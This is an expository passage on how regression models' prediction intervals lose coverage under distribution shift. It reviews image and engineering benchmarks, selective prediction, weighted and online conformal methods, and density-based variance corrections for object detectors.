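In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested how well 90% prediction intervals keep their coverage when test images differ from the training images. They collected eight image data sets, four of them medical, and added four variants of the two synthetic ones. Each data set has between 6,592 and 20,614 training images of 64 × 64 pixels.

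They compared five methods that always output an interval: conformal prediction with a fixed width, a plain ensemble of five networks, a single network with a Gaussian output, an ensemble of five of these, and a network that predicts quantiles. Before testing, they adjusted every method's intervals to contain exactly 90% of the targets in a validation set, which came from the same source as the training data. The table gives coverage on the test images in percent, averaged over five models or ensembles:

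| Predicted number | Change in the test images | Conformal | Plain ensemble | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in a synthetic image | none | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cells | trained on 50–150, tested on 1–200 | 55 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 52 |
| Cells | trained without 50–150, tested on 1–200 | 64 | 68 | 66 | 71 | 64 |
| Angle of a synthetic chair | none | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
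| Angle | trained on 15–75°, tested on 0–90° | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| Angle | trained without 30–60°, tested on 0–90° | 66 | 75 | 69 | 73 | 70 |
| Wealth of a region, from satellite images | other African countries | 87 | 87 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
| Volume of the heart's left ventricle | filled hearts instead of contracted ones | 60 | 71 | 73 | 80 | 71 |
| Area of a brain tumour | other scans from the same collection | 89 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 88 |
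| Area of a skin lesion | Australia instead of Austria | 71 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 72 |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | other hospitals | 84 | 81 | 59 | 55 | 68 |
| Area of buildings, from the air | rural Austria instead of two US cities | 64 | 77 | 70 | 81 | 76 |

All five methods were well calibrated on the two data sets without a shift, but none reached 90% coverage on any of the six real data sets. The conformal method did no better than the rest. Its guarantee holds only when cases are exchangeable, and Gustafsson and colleagues warn that such guarantees may create a false sense of security.

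The coverage figures also understate how badly the intervals did on unfamiliar targets. When the training angles ran from 15° to 75°, about two thirds of the test angles were in that range. If coverage there stayed at 90%, those angles contributed 60 percentage points to the overall coverage. The Gaussian ensemble's overall coverage was 62%, so its intervals would have contained only about 5% of the angles outside the training range. The same calculation for the cell counts between 1 and 200 gives about 27%.

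The two ensembles did best overall on the real data sets, but the Gaussian ensemble had the lowest coverage of all on cell nuclei. Its intervals on the validation images were wider than the conformal method's (an average of 1,109 pixels against 994), but at the new hospitals they contained far fewer of the true values. This suggests that the predicted σ shrank on the new images, but worse predictions of the mean could also explain it, and Gustafsson and colleagues don't know the cause.

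Coverage fell step by step as the range of test targets widened. With real images, it is harder to predict how damaging a change will be. The building detector, trained on Austin and Chicago, was expected to do better on Vienna or a county in Washington state than on rural Austria, but the results showed no clear pattern. Coverage generally fell further where the average error grew more, but measuring that growth requires true values for the new images.

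### Refusing unfamiliar images

Selective prediction means detecting unfamiliar images and withholding the network's predictions for them. Gustafsson and colleagues computed a score for each image and set the threshold to reject 5% of the validation images. They tried several scores with the single Gaussian network, the simplest being its predicted variance.

Two others use the network's features, the 512 numbers that it computes from an image before its output layers. For the feature density, they fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the features of the training images, and the network refused any image whose features had a low density under that mixture. For the nearest-neighbour score, they computed the average distance to the ten most similar training images. The table shows coverage on the images that the network answered, with the share it refused in brackets:

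| Data set | No refusals | Feature density | Nearest neighbours | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, tested on 1–200 after 50–150 | 54% | 89% (46%) | 86% (43%) | 69% (31%) |
| Chair angle, trained without 30–60° | 69% | 91% (35%) | 91% (33%) | 69% (2%) |
| Heart volume | 73% | 75% (29%) | 74% (9%) | 75% (31%) |
| Skin lesions | 80% | 82% (15%) | 81% (7%) | 80% (22%) |
| Cell nuclei | 59% | 60% (9%) | 61% (15%) | 59% (0.1%) |
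| Buildings | 70% | 77% (35%) | 65% (16%) | 73% (29%) |

Feature density worked almost perfectly on the synthetic images. On the chairs, it rejected 35% of the images, close to the third that showed unfamiliar angles. But it helped only a little on the real images. For heart volumes, it rejected 29% of the images and coverage rose by two points, so the intervals for the rejected images would have had about 68% coverage, not much worse than the rest. On buildings, the nearest-neighbour score lowered coverage. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need better models of what is familiar, but leave the question open.

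An ensemble can also reject the images on which its networks disagree most. On heart volumes, the Gaussian ensemble rejected 31% of the images this way, and coverage fell from 80% on all images to 76% on those it kept. The rejected images must have had about 87% coverage. Disagreement widens the intervals, so this rule removed many cases whose intervals were suitably wide and kept the overconfident ones. The hand-over rule described earlier fails in the same way.

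Rejecting a third of all scans may be acceptable in a hospital where a doctor can measure them instead. A car can do without distance estimates for a third of pedestrians only if it has another sensor or can slow down.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a developer can give more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and co-authors proposed in 2019, uses the ratio of the two input distributions:

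w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

For a new case x, the score of each calibration case xᵢ receives the share w(xᵢ)/(Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)) of the total weight. The new case receives the rest, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. The width q is the smallest score at which the cumulative share reaches 90%.

In the school example, each child has weight 0.40/0.02 = 20 and each adult 0.60/0.98 ≈ 0.61. With 20 children among 1,000 calibration cases, q must be large enough to cover nearly all the adults and 16 of the children. That restores 90% coverage on the new street. But if most of the children's errors are around 20 m, everyone's interval becomes about ±20 m, because the weights change the mix of children and adults that q is calibrated for but don't improve the network's ability to distinguish them.

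Large weights also make the calibration set less informative. The effective number of cases, commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw², is about 120 here instead of 1,000. If the calibration set had contained only two children, each would have weight 200. A new child would then have 17% of the total weight, which is more than the 10% miss rate allowed for the interval, so q would be infinite and the method would effectively abstain.

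*KMM-CP* (2026) states that the guarantee holds only if the relation between input and target is the same as in the calibration data, and if every kind of input that now occurs could have appeared in that data. The wider lens violates the first condition, and a person lying in the road may violate the second.

The original proof also assumes that the ratio is known, but developers usually have to estimate it. They can do this by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which requires new images but no new distances. This is difficult for high-dimensional inputs, so *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) proposes a regression method that avoids estimating the ratio. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal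 prediction under covariate shift*, studies the coverage for the one set that a developer has, and shows that aiming for a somewhat higher level can protect against a set that happens to give low coverage. The right increase is hard to choose. In one example the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere, and any bound based on the largest ratio effectively divides the size of the calibration set by 21.

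*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives a diagnostic for whether the relation has stayed the same. As the lens example shows, new images alone are not enough to check this.

### What reweighting achieves on engineering data

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared weighted conformal prediction with 11 other methods on seven engineering data sets. All methods produced 95% intervals and were tuned only on the old data. In the mild shifts, the new cases overlapped with the old ones but had a different mix. In the severe shifts, the new cases in five data sets lay entirely outside the old range. For example, the concrete was more than 28 days old, or the power plant was in the hottest quarter of its operating hours. In the other two data sets, the relation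 between inputs and output changed because a jet engine developed a new kind of fault or a low-cost air-quality sensor went from autumn into winter.

Without a shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test cases on every data set. Under the severe shifts, the average coverage of the 11 methods that always make a prediction was between 40% and 75%. Even under the mild shifts, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average.

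The weighted method's coverage stayed near 95% on the cases it answered, but it abstained on 85% of cases under the severe shifts. On the five data sets with entirely new ranges it abstained on 98%, which is the right response when the calibration data contain nothing relevant. Under the mild shifts, Lawal and colleagues knew the exact weights, and the method abstained just as often with those as with estimated ones, so better estimates wouldn't have helped, at least there. The intervals the method did give were not always reliable. It gave few for concrete strength, and only 67% of those contained the true value.

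Judging by the two abstention figures, the method answered about half the cases in the two data sets where the relation between inputs and target had changed. Its guarantee doesn't apply there, and it can't detect the change. On any single input of the air-quality sensor, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, so the new readings resembled the earlier ones even though their relation to the target had changed.

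### Updating the intervals as errors arrive

When true values become available soon after each prediction, a system can correct its intervals during use. A simple rule changes the half-width q after every case:

new q = q + η(miss − 0.1)

Here "miss" is 1 if the true value was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside. With η = 0.5 m, a miss widens the next interval by 0.45 m on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.05 m, so nine hits cancel one miss. A related method, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the target coverage instead of the width.

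Adding up the changes over T cases gives

observed miss rate − 0.1 = (final q − initial q)/(ηT)

If q changes by no more than 20 m in total, the miss rate over 1,000 cases is within four points of 10%. This bound holds however the data change, so unlike reweighting, it also works for the lens. For people at 30 m, q has to grow from 1.645 m to about 4.6 m, which takes at least seven misses. That many misses may wreck a car, but a service that forecasts electricity demand can probably tolerate them.

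The rule also depends on learning the true values after making predictions. A weather service can measure the temperature it forecast a day earlier, but a hospital may never learn the true volume of a tumour. A car could check its camera's estimates against a laser sensor's measurements, but only for objects that the laser detects.

The long-run average can also hide errors on the same group as before. Suppose one pedestrian in 20 is a child whom the network places 20 m too far away. With a small η, q settles at about 1.9 m. The intervals then contain about 95% of the adults and none of the children, which gives the intended overall miss rate of 10%.

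### Making σ grow with unfamiliarity

A third response builds the caution into the predicted variance, as Gaussian processes typically do. How fast their σ grows away from the training data depends on the kernel, a formula the developer chooses to measure how similar two inputs are. Lawal and colleagues found that Gaussian processes sometimes reached full coverage only because their intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of targets. Choosing the kernel on the old data changed coverage under severe shift by up to 47 points, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Improvements from tuning on the old data carried over to mild shifts but were almost uncorrelated with improvements under severe ones (a rank correlation of 0.04).

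Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, argue that distance from the training data is a poor guide to uncertainty on its own, because some unfamiliar inputs are easy to predict. Their method makes the uncertainty about the weights depend on the new input, which an ordinary Bayesian neural network doesn't do. To train it without any new data, they draw many small random samples from the training set, some of which differ from the whole by chance. They prove that one of these samples will resemble the new data, but the proof assumes that the new inputs fall in regions the training data already cover, so it helps least with the inputs that are least like the training data.

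They tested the method on a straight line whose noise increases with the input, training on inputs from 0 to 0.5 and testing up to 1. The method's RMSE was 0.068, compared with 0.081 to 0.488 for three earlier methods, and they report that only their method predicted the right pattern of noise. On three real regression data sets, it had the lowest RMSE or was close to it, but those results measure only accuracy and don't show whether σ was right.

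For cars, the most relevant test is the May 2026 work by Beemelmanns and colleagues on locating objects in three dimensions. Their detector computes a list of 256 features for each object, and a separate model estimates how common such features were among correctly detected training objects. A number z expresses how far this density is from its average on the calibration set. The corrected variance is

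(sσ² + b) · (1 + γ tanh(cz))

They fit s, b and c on ordinary calibration data, so even the response to unfamiliar objects comes from data without a shift. They then tested the detectors on ten kinds of corruption, such as snow or changes in brightness, each at three levels of severity. The table gives the miscalibration area for object position, in percent:

| Detector and test data | No correction | Rescaling only | Rescaling with density |
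|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, ordinary | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Camera, corrupted | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Camera, Boston to Singapore | 10.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| Laser, ordinary | 4.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Laser, corrupted | 6.4 | 5.3 | 4.0 |

Using density helped in every shifted test, most clearly on the corrupted laser data. It hardly helped the detector trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, which kept most of its miscalibration.

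The formula also limits how much density can raise the variance, even for a severe error. The density factor lies between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, and γ can't exceed 1 without risking a negative variance. An unfamiliar object can therefore get at most twice the variance, or 1.41 times the σ. A pedestrian with r = −20 would still have r = −14. Beemelmanns and colleagues bounded the factor to prevent extreme corrections, which is sensible for the average object but rules out the correction this pedestrian needs.

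### How large were the misses?

The miscalibration area, the coverage figures of Gustafsson and colleagues, and the guarantees for weighted and online conformal intervals all concern only how often intervals contain the true value, not how far they miss it. The chair images suggest how large a miss can be. When the training angles ran from 15° to 75°, the Gaussian ensemble's intervals averaged 0.77° wide on the validation images. If the ensemble never predicted an angle below 15° and kept its intervals that narrow, its prediction for a chair at 5° would be off by at least 10°, about 26 times the interval's half-width. The published coverage of 62% would be the same if every such angle fell only a tenth of a degree outside its interval.

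Lawal and colleagues rank methods by the Winkler score, which takes the size of misses into account. For a 95% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. Under severe shift, they detected no systematic difference in how the methods ranked, so there is no evidence that any of them reliably avoids large misses. They also found that coverage fell most where prediction errors had grown most. In these tests, deep ensembles still assigned larger σ to predictions with larger errors, but their σ values were too small. Rescaling could correct this if measured true values from the new conditions were available.

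Like the CRPS, the Winkler score penalises a large miss heavily but barely distinguishes a confident miss from an extremely confident one. For an error of 20 m, the score is about 78 with σ = 20 m, 726 with σ = 1 m and 793 with σ = 0.1 m. The expected tail loss does distinguish them, but none of the image benchmarks described here reported it for shifted images.
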